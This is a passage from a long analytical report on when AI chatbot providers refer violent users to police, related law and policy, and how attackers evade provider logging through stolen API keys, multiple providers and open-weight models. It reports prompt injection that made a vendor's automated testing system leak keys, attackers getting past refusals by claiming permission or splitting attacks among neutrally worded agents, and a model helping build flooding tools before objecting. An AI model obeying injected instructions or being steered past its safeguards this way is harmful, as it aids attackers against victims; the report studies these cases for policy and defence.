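No provider in these cases is known to have stopped a violent attacker because of practical questions alone. The two people arrested had both allegedly said they wanted to hurt someone. The man planning to attack a public building could keep that to himself, though he might find it difficult over months of lonely preparation.

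Chatbots may draw out more of these admissions than a search engine would, because they answer sympathetically and keep the conversation going. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, told Bond that chatbots' agreeable, validating design can become dangerous when users are "spiraling or contemplating harmful actions". Their sympathy might therefore lead an angry user to reveal a plan and also encourage him to carry it out.

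### Would the people arrested have attacked?

The evidence that Zhou was dangerous goes beyond what he told ChatGPT. He was harassing a real woman, had set a deadline for killing her and was also threatening her family. He claimed to have bought several guns, though according to 박, his lawyer later said he owned none. He apparently did not attack anyone in the two months covered by the messages.

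The plea deal doesn't settle whether he was about to kill her. Prosecutors who believed he was might have been reluctant to accept probation, but they had to charge him with what they could prove, and it is much easier to prove that someone sent threats than that he would have carried them out.

The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the report to the FBI "plausibly prevented harm". An AI system wrote that summary from news coverage, so the summary adds no independent evidence about Zhou's intentions. The judgment is reasonable if harm includes the stalking, which was already under way.

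Less is known about Heller. She allegedly threatened to attack immediately but had not done so 20 hours later, which might suggest that she was venting. The claim about a new gun suggests that she was serious, but Dellinger doesn't report whether the police found one. Prosecutors can charge her for the written threat without showing that she had prepared an attack.

Anthropic's reviewers knew none of this when they had to decide whether to call the police. Staying silent could have allowed a shooting, and calling could have led to someone who was only angry being arrested and charged with a felony.

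### Why these cases don't give a detection rate

Providers flagged at least three of the six people in the table. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they flagged the other three. The share flagged among all violent people who use chatbots is even less certain, because the six cases are not a random sample.

The public usually learns about a case after someone carries out an attack and investigators look at the chat history, or after a provider's report leads to an arrest and a reporter finds the court file. The public rarely hears about police visits that led to no charge or banned users who never hurt anyone.

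In a hypothetical year, a provider refers 200 users to the police, ten of whom would otherwise have attacked someone. It misses another 15 attackers. Newspapers report five of the referrals that led to arrests and three of the attacks where the attacker had used a chatbot.

A reader who counted these stories would conclude that the provider had caught five of eight attackers, or 63%, when it had actually caught ten of 25, or 40%. If only one of the 200 people referred would have attacked anyone, the provider would have caught one of 16, or about 6%, but newspapers could still carry the same eight stories.

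Press coverage also changes over time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware story that called Heller's conversation at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. These cases may have appeared in the press because providers began reporting more users after Tumbler Ridge, or because reporters began looking for them.

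Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told Bond that the public shouldn't have to wait for an investigation or a lawsuit to learn about these cases. Even full figures on flags and referrals would leave some uncertainty about how many attacks were prevented, because nobody can know what a person would have done if the police hadn't visited.

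## When does a flagged conversation reach the police?

A conversation with a chatbot can reach the police in two ways. The provider can report the user on its own initiative, which is called a referral, or the police can demand records about someone they are already investigating. Only a referral can reveal a plot that nobody outside the company suspects.

Police usually need a subpoena or a warrant to get records. In an emergency they can ask without one, and the provider decides whether to answer. Either way, they need a starting point, such as a name, an email address or a phone seized during an arrest. American police have sometimes made Google identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase. They could try the same with a chatbot company, but they would do so to solve a crime they already knew about.

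If someone plans to attack a public building and tells only a chatbot, the police will probably not learn of the plan beforehand unless the provider decides to report it.

### What the companies count as an emergency

OpenAI's earlier rule let reviewers refer a user to the police only if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the rule.

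OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 but did not report her to the police, under the kind of test that requires a credible and imminent threat. A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the attack seems close. Both are hard to judge from a chat. A strict reviewer might look for a target, a weapon and a date, and so pass over someone who wrote about shootings for days without naming a place.

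In February 2026 O'Leary told Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI repeated this in its April post on community safety, but it still described the test as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". So reviewers can act on less complete evidence, but they still have to believe violence is imminent. The post doesn't list the "structured criteria" that investigators use to rate the risk.

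OpenAI seems to have started revising the test before the Tumbler Ridge attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in the experts "several months ago", and the attack came 16 days before the letter. If OpenAI had applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have found the attacker's in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such search. It would have taken fairly little work, because reviewers had already picked those accounts out from hundreds of millions of others.

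Anthropic's policy on government requests says that it normally discloses user information only in response to valid legal process. It makes an exception if it believes that an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death and that disclosing the information without delay may prevent it. Anthropic's report of a Florida user in September suggests that the company applies a similar standard when no government has asked for information. Google's general policy on government requests also allows it to disclose information to prevent death or serious physical harm.

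Under any of these rules, if the man asks in March about a building he plans to attack in June, a reviewer could find his questions worrying and still conclude that no attack is imminent.

### What the published figures leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Since OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer.

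At two homicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to Canada's rate, a population of 200 million would have about 1,000 homicides in a quarter. Most killers presumably don't discuss their plans with ChatGPT, so OpenAI couldn't have reported nearly that many. But 200 referrals from a population that large suggest the test is still strict.

The other figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Trust &amp; transparency*.

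| What OpenAI counted | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Its own referrals to law enforcement | July–September | Over 200 |
| Government requests for data other than content, such as account details | January–June | 620 |
| Government requests for content, such as prompts and answers | January–June | 146 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January–June | 28 |
| Reports of child sexual exploitation to a US clearing house | January–June | 126,597 |

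If OpenAI continued at its third-quarter rate, it would make about 400 referrals in six months, roughly half the 794 government requests it received in the first half of the year. But the two totals measure different things, because governments also request records in cases of fraud, hacking and many other crimes, and the totals don't show how many requests concerned violence.

Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI didn't break down the referrals by outcome or place, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the police found 100 people with weapons or 200 people who were venting, or whether the looser criteria produced more referrals. The place matters because a referral that leads to a welfare check in one country might lead to a beating in another. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026,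 with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it hasn't specifically promised to include outcomes.

OpenAI reported child exploitation about 700 times a day, more than 300 times as often as it made the referrals in the first row. The law requires those reports, and providers can use hash-matching to find known images without judging anyone's intent. They can't identify threats in chats this way, so they would face much harder decisions even if the law required them to report threats.

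No police force appears to have published figures on how useful the referrals are. The best evidence is the case of Darren Zhou, whom OpenAI reported for threatening his ex-girlfriend. 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that detectives compared his ChatGPT messages with the texts he had sent her, found a consistent pattern and judged the threat credible. They arrested him about six days after the FBI passed on the records, so any long delay was mostly before the local police were involved.

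Zhou had also told ChatGPT that his ex-girlfriend didn't know about the threats he was making in the chats. She could have reported the harassment but not those threats, so the police learned something from the log that they would probably not have learned from anyone else.

One useful referral is weak evidence about the other 200 or so. OpenAI's October post linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference, but a company will naturally choose examples that went well.

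### What the law permits and requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when communications providers can disclose the content of users' messages. In an emergency, however, a provider may give content to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. As APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) explains, this disclosure is voluntary, so a provider that sees a threat and doesn't report it doesn't break the Act.

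The exception may partly explain why the companies' tests emphasise whether a threat is imminent. A lawyer would find it easier to defend reporting a man who says he'll attack tomorrow than one who might attack next year.

APPSO compares the providers with the therapists in *Tarasoff*, a California case. In 1969 a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

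The comparison is imperfect because an AI provider has a word-for-word record of a threat, but its reviewers have never met the person who wrote it and may not know whether the intended victim exists. The case is still a useful warning, because the police received a referral and the woman died anyway. A provider that can identify the intended victim may also need to make sure someone warns that person.

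Some Canadians want Parliament to impose a duty to report. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) argues that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities to dangerous behaviour. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. Giansante sees no good reason to let AI companies set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they face no penalty for getting them wrong.

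That is a strong argument for outside rules, but the comparison with banks also suggests that such rules could lead to too many reports. A bank that faces penalties for missing a suspicious payment has good reason to report anything doubtful. An AI provider under a similar duty would probably do the same, and the police would have to sort through the reports.

Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to regulate chatbots but caution against making reports to the police the priority. They worry about privacy and rights under the Canadian Charter, including protection against unreasonable searches. They also think a focus on reporting would distract from companies' earlier decisions about chatbot design. Calling the police after a chatbot has encouraged a user's violent fantasies for six months is a poor substitute for fixing the chatbot.

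The Canadian government's proposal, Bill C-34, is closer to Owen and Hayes's approach. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a chatbot service would have to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available.

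The bill would not require the service to call the police. Providers would have to publish safety plans with statistics on flags and moderation. To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media* adds that chatbot services would have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting crises. Outsiders could then judge those thresholds, though Parliament would still largely let the companies choose them. An expressed intention triggers the interruption, so a planner who asked only practical questions would avoid it.

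The government introduced the bill on 10 June 2026. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the bill had reached the House of Commons heritage committee by early November, and that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Much of the debate has been about a different part of the bill, which would ban social media accounts for children under 16. DLA Piper expects that all the provisions could take years to come into force, even if Parliament passes the bill quickly.

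The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had promised action in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had already said the bill fell short of what the province wanted. In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make sure someone is accountable for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

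American states have also begun to regulate chatbots. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It doesn't require them to report threats against other people to the police.

### British Columbia's lawsuit

A court could create a duty to report before any legislature does. On 21 September 2026 Sharma announced that British Columbia had sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco for not notifying the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province accuses OpenAI's leaders of rejecting a recommendation from the company's review team. The province also argues that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. No court has tested these allegations.

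Sharma said the province sued in California because OpenAI made the decision there. The victims and their families had already filed similar claims in the state. A week before her announcement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of those claims, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

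The province argues in its filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call could have, but the province may have to persuade a court that the police would have acted on it. OpenAI's list of local institutions suggests the company would point to other people who might have intervened.

If the province wins, every provider will have a strong reason to report more users. A company might owe millions for failing to warn police before a massacre, while someone the police visited unnecessarily would probably have a much weaker claim against it.

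### How low should the threshold be?

A lower threshold for reporting users to the police should catch more plots, but each additional plot caught is likely to require reporting more harmless users than the last. In a hypothetical example, reviewers sort users who wrote about violence in one quarter into three groups. The most alarming group has 200 users, 10 of whom would attack someone. The next has 2,000 users and another 10 attackers, and the least alarming has 50,000 users and 15 attackers.

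| Whom the provider refers | People referred | Attackers among them | Harmless people referred per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most alarming group only | 200 | 10 | 19 |
| The two most alarming groups | 2,200 | 20 | 109 |
| All three groups | 52,200 | 35 | about 1,490 |

Moving from the first row to the second doubles the number of attackers referred. It also sends the police to another 1,990 harmless people, or 199 for each additional attacker. Some voters would accept that to prevent ten murders. Moving to the third row adds 15 attackers, but also about 3,300 harmless people for each of them, and the police would probably stop taking the referrals seriously.

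A police referral can seriously harm someone who poses no threat. Armed officers may arrive at the home of a person already in distress, or a detective may question a novelist about a fictional murder.

The table also assumes that people keep writing the same things whatever the provider does. APPSO warns that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, so people who need help would hide the thoughts that show they need it. Suppose the provider moved to the second row and half of the 20 attackers stopped confiding in the chatbot or switched to another service. The provider would then refer 10 attackers, the same number as before, along with as many as 1,990 additional harmless people.

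Nobody knows how large this effect is, because people who keep quiet leave no record. It probably depends on publicity as well as the threshold, since one widely reported arrest may frighten more users than many unpublicized welfare checks.

OpenAI treats users who threaten themselves differently from those who threaten others. According to APPSO, its policy is not to report self-harm to the police, which gives suicidal users less reason to hide. This distinction doesn't work for someone like Zhou, who talks of killing another person and then himself.

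Providers can also alert people other than the police. In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivated a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. A parent may know whether the child is writing a story and whether there is a gun in the house. A mistaken alert to a parent does less harm than a mistaken police referral, so a provider can reasonably alert a parent on weaker evidence. The alert could backfire if the parent were the intended victim.

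### Banning the user or watching him

OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately when it finds a serious enough violation. This stops the model from helping the user, and few companies would want to defend leaving a suspected killer's account open. But a banned user can open another account or switch to another service, and the provider may lose track of him.

The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another account after OpenAI closed her first. If OpenAI had left the first one open and had reviewers keep reading it, they might have seen her become more dangerous. In the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, an account that stayed open after a refused request later exposed the operation. But watching a smear campaign is much safer than watching a possible mass shooting.

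Watching a flagged user works badly if the model keeps giving him useful answers. OpenAI's October post described measures short of a ban. ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It will also be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The more cautious answers could let reviewers keep watching a user while the model gives him little help. Ending a chat or pausing an account would alert him, as a ban does.

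In the United States, the constitutional limits on police searches generally don't apply when a company searches its own logs for its own reasons. But if the police request the search, a court may treat the company as their agent and exclude the evidence unless they had a warrant. Investigators can get a court order to monitor an account, but they need enough evidence to justify one.

Having a chatbot keep an angry man talking so that the police can collect evidence would also be an ethical problem. It might encourage him, and it would give other users good reason to stop trusting the chatbot.

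When reviewers consider a user dangerous, it is probably best to contact the police first, then restrict what the model will tell him, and close the account once the police have had a chance to respond. That requires a police contact who answers within hours, and in February O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. If the provider doesn't intend to tell the police at all, there is much less reason to keep the account open and monitor it, because its employees can read the man's messages but can't search his home or take away his gun.

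## Can attackers avoid the logs with stolen accounts or open-weight models?

Attackers can avoid some of the logging, though doing so usually has drawbacks. Someone who uses a stolen account still leaves a log, but the name and payment details in it belong to somebody else. An attacker who divides the work among several providers shows each of them only part of the plan. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider records his prompts, but the model is usually weaker. These are all forms of displacement, where attackers move from a monitored service to one with less monitoring or none.

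### Using somebody else's account

Developers' software usually identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can send requests, which the provider records and bills as the owner's. A thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. Anthropic points out that using a stolen key also disguises the thief's activity as the owner's.

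In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-50029. Anthropic's customers had accidentally exposed the keys, and the hacktivist rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

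Anthropic still worked out a great deal. It counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of them. It also found a search engine for looking up people linked to the targeted political movement, which held tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data. Anthropic concluded that one person had built it. Much of this presumably came from the content of the requests, which was the same no matter whose key the hacktivist used. The keys did help hide the hacktivist's identity. Anthropic published IP addresses and websites that the hacktivist had used, but no name.

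Attackers can change accounts more easily than they can change what they are working on. In the ShinyHunters cases, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, the attacker who used a stolen key for three weeks broke into a French retail chain and continued an earlier attack on a charity. An affiliate with the alias "frkoo" also kept building an online shop for stolen card details, disguised as a French police website. Anyone who already knew about the shop could have recognised its owner as the person using the borrowed account.

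GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking sites, set out to steal AI access. The attacker hid malicious instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed the vendor's keys for several providers' models. The attacker's software then continued the attacks with the stolen keys instead of its own. The attacker used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in about four days. The attacker wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

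Switching accounts during an attack might give the attacker away. If one account stops attacking a target and another takes over minutes later with the same tools, a provider that compares accounts has good reason to link them.

Other criminals buy their access. Thieves sell keys and logins to brokers, who supply resellers, and the resellers use up one stolen account after another. Buyers can't be sure what they are getting. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole the customers' real Claude logins. A criminal who bought this access to avoid Anthropic's logs would have been sending his prompts through the group's servers.

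Some attackers take over a victim's AI model. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had built an AI agent to do this. If the victim runs the model on its own server, any record of the prompts is also on that server, and the victim may not know to check it.

The owner of a stolen key may notice an unexpectedly large bill and contact the provider, which would never get such a tip about an attacker's own account. The provider also knows what the owner normally does, so requests to break into a network are much more suspicious from a hotel's booking assistant than from a security company. But a large customer may not notice some extra use, and if it has a zero-data-retention contract, the provider may have stored little for investigators to read.

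Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed any of these attackers, and its cases necessarily leave out any thieves it missed.

Stolen accounts create a further problem in violent cases. If the man planning to attack a public building used a stolen ChatGPT account and a reviewer referred him to the police, officers might go to the account owner's home. They could still protect the building if the man had named it. The owner could tell them that somebody else had been using the account, though they might not believe it straight away.

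### Dividing the work among providers

One hacker used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies, according to an OALABS Research report that Lawfare described in 2026. Each provider's logs would have covered only the work done with its own model.

Some groups have tools for spreading their requests across accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used relay software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. That group had targeted governments in South and South-East Asia. Another China-linked group tried a program that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them, so a ban would disrupt its work much less.

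Splitting work across providers weakens any monitor that depends on an account's history. If a user gets a fake login page, an email template and hosting instructions from three providers, a running list like Magnet's would have only one entry at each, and no provider would have a reason to investigate.

Hiding isn't always the reason attackers use several models. A hacker may find one model better at writing code and another better at checking it, as many honest programmers do. Either way, each provider's logs record only part of the work.

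Providers share some of what they learn, privately with other companies and publicly in their threat reports. If Anthropic publishes an IP address that an attacker used, OpenAI can search its own logs for it and may find that an ordinary-looking account belongs to a known attacker. Google also recommends that providers look for network traffic associated with relay services. Attackers who use a relay to hide may therefore draw attention as a group.

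This kind of sharing works once somebody has recognised the attacker. It does little when the activity each provider sees looks harmless, because none of them has anything to report. To find such an attacker, the companies would have to compare the records of users who had done nothing suspicious. That would require a file on each user across several companies, a far greater intrusion than sharing a criminal's IP address.

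Google's May 2026 report also describes an attack discovered without the AI provider's logs. Criminals were planning a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google obtained their exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw, and worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan. The code had the textbook style of AI writing and contained an invented severity score. Google was confident that an AI model had helped but didn't think it was Gemini. It could have been a competitor's hosted model, in which case that company might have had a log, or an open-weight model that left no provider with one.

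### Have attackers moved to open-weight models?

Some attackers have, but nobody has measured how many. The best direct evidence comes from an August 2026 study in which Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined records from attackers' machines. One Spanish-speaking attacker asked a model to help find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model refused. After a long time trying to persuade it, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safeguards, which did the work quickly.

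The attacker's agent then copied one app's database, which had more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. Talos doesn't say whether the uncensored model ran on the attacker's own hardware or somebody else's. If it ran on a rented service, the company providing that service may have had a log.

There is less evidence about governments. The Chinese law enforcement user whose reports OpenAI read in ChatGPT wrote that teams in one province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

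Other evidence often cited for a shift concerns what attackers discuss or could obtain.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's records studied by Talos | One attacker switched to an uncensored model after refusals | Where the model ran |
| Work reports seen by OpenAI | A user wrote that Chinese teams had tried local models | Whether they had |
| AI-written exploit found by Google | Criminals probably used an AI model other than Gemini | Which model they used |
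| Posts collected by Flashpoint | Criminals talk a great deal about AI | How many of them run open-weight models |
| Models listed on Hugging Face | Uncensored models are easy to find | Who downloads them, and for what |

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted over 22 million posts about AI and crime in the first half of the year, and concluded that criminals now have easy access to open-source AI. But the same advertisement can appear thousands of times, and someone who praises a model on a forum may never have run it. Flashpoint also sells threat intelligence, so it has some incentive to make the threat sound large.

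In July, Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Many people who download these models are probably researchers, hobbyists or adults who want to write sexual fiction.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious picture. Criminals of varying skill were investing in self-hosted models but complained among themselves that these performed worse than commercial ones. Much stronger open-weight models came out later, in the summer and autumn, so some of the complaints may be out of date. Because skilled attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums, according to Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives*, the people best able to run a local model are also the hardest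 to count.

In May, Google still saw both state-sponsored groups and criminals using commercial models. These attackers pooled accounts, which suggests that they thought the hosted models were worth the extra effort.

Providers' figures could easily hide a shift to local models. Suppose again that there are 100 attackers, half of them careless, and that a provider catches 35 of the careless ones and five of the careful ones. If 40 of the careful attackers move to local models, the provider will catch about 36 of the 60 who remain. Its detection rate will rise from 40% to 60%, which would look like a modest success to the provider, even though it catches four fewer attackers.

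Researchers could look instead for a rise in attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model. A wave of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view that open-weight models have not caused a sudden jump in harm, but he is now nervous about it. The wave doesn't show whether he is right, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a flaw doesn't show which model was used to find it.

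### How much weaker are the models?

The best open-weight models are about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them on an index of general ability. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

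The gap seems to be larger in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) measured it for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly smaller gap for an earlier model. Its study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks where a model had to carry out a long attack by itself.

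| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | General | 177 days |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking: short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking: simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

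AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed. The real gap may be wider than some of these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. This may be because some developers train their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

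CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

But an attacker doesn't necessarily need the strongest model. Apart from one case of illicit copying, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable or Mythos. The hacker in the OALABS report managed with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. People have been able to download GLM-5.2 since the summer, so a model close to those the hacker used is now available without an account.

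The comparison is rough because AISI's networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the hacker may have contributed a lot of skill. Lawfare wrote in mid-2026 that attackers could not simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but that such models were already speeding up experts' work.

A model's age also matters less when the attacker is racing against a software update rather than the newest AI. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the fix appears in the public code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and had it work out how to attack people who were still waiting for the update. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. A better closed model might have been faster or cheaper,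 but GLM-5.3 was fast enough.

This was a controlled test. Lambert notes that the exploit took files from a user's computer only if the user visited a particular website, so an attacker would still have to get people to go there.

The man planning to attack a public building needs even less from a model. A model from last year would probably be good enough to help him think through a schedule or compare two entrances. A short lag gives software companies some time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools, but it doesn't protect a building whose weaknesses stay the same. The older model would lack current information, such as this month's opening hours, but if he looked that up online, his search engine or internet company could have a record instead.

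### Hardware, skill and refusals

The strongest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would need about 550 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A top graphics card for gamers has about 32 gigabytes. An attacker would need at least 18 such cards, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and would have to make them work together.

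An attacker could run a smaller model on a single graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI within a year. If that still holds, an attacker with a good gaming computer is up to a year behind the best AI, compared with three to seven months for someone with access to a small data centre.

To keep his prompts private, an attacker using an open-weight model has to run it on hardware he owns or rents. The low prices in some comparisons don't cover this. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it used the developers' advertised prices for models on their own servers. An attacker paying those prices would send his requests through a company that could log them.

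Moving to an open-weight model also takes skill, and novices have less of it. In the Talos study, experienced attackers built sophisticated systems with AI, while beginners often ended up with programs that barely worked and that they couldn't fix. A weaker model makes this problem worse because beginners have to notice and correct more of its mistakes.

In return, an attacker using an open-weight model gets fewer refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it to refuse less, and nobody can ban them or withdraw their copy.

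This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because refusals by hosted models didn't stop most of the attackers Talos studied. An attacker who can already get a hosted model to help has less reason to use a weaker open-weight model. He may still want to avoid the logs, but many of the attackers in providers' threat reports evidently didn't give them enough thought.

### What traces remain

An attacker who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company may still leave a log. But the company may not keep prompts, and a small one may have no classifiers or investigators. The police would also have to find out which of many hosts to ask. If the attacker used a Chinese developer's own service, the log might be in China, and an American or European police force could find it very hard to get.

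An attacker who wants more control can rent a server and install an open-weight model himself. The rental company wouldn't normally log his prompts, but it may have records of who paid, the IP address he connected from and how long he used the machine. These records help confirm a suspicion but are nearly useless for finding a suspect, because thousands of students and small companies rent the same machines to run the same models. The rental account might also be stolen, just as an API key might be.

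Transmit Security, a company that sells fraud prevention, similarly says that when a model runs locally, the provider can't see the prompts, but the attacker's other infrastructure can still leave evidence. A hacker has to connect to the victim's network and send stolen data somewhere, and a bomber has to buy materials, which leaves traces whichever model they use.

The prompts may remain on the attacker's own computer, where coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save records. Talos based its study on such files. It calls the collection significant but doesn't say how many attackers or conversations it includes. One case contained five sessions about a bulk email operation, and another contained 64 sessions by a Portuguese-speaking penetration tester. A third had only two sessions, in which the AI took more than 4,200 actions with its tools.

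Talos found attackers using AI mainly to write malicious software, expand criminal operations, and look for security flaws. Even with the full prompts, Talos often could not tell whether the people looking for flaws were criminals or honest researchers. It thought one user was probably legitimate. That user's workspace listed which of a company's systems they had permission to test and what the company would pay for each kind of flaw. The Portuguese-speaking tester seemed to do some real consulting work but also had the AI try about 1.9 million passwords on a website.

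Most of the attackers got help simply by claiming to own the target or to have permission. Others broke the work into small tasks. One toolkit, called Hephaestus, divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents and described their jobs in neutral language, so that no agent had instructions for the whole attack. Talos found little or no sign of objections from the models. However, anyone who found the toolkit's files could read the whole plan.

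In another case, the model objected, but only after the attacker had a working tool. A beginner who claimed to be testing a home network's defences had the model build tools for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly once later messages suggested that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people.

Files on a computer can also reveal things the attacker never meant to record. A Russian-speaking fraudster's standing instructions, which told the model not to question his intentions, included file locations that revealed a username. A French-speaking attacker left no conversations, but his instruction file described a system for stealing passwords and contained working notes in French.

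Sometimes the records don't show that AI was used in the crime. Talos found that a Turkish-speaking attacker had used hundreds of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. His AI conversations were about repairing servers and running several assistants at once, and they didn't establish that AI had helped build the mining operation. A prosecutor could use the files to show what he was doing with his servers, but would need other evidence for the rest of the case.

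The study can't show how many attackers have stopped using hosted models. Talos describes prompt logs as traces left by cloud-based models, so its collection probably includes few people who ran everything locally. The collection also depends on attackers' mistakes, so careful attackers are less likely to appear in it. The Telegram attacker's switch is visible because records from before and after it survived.

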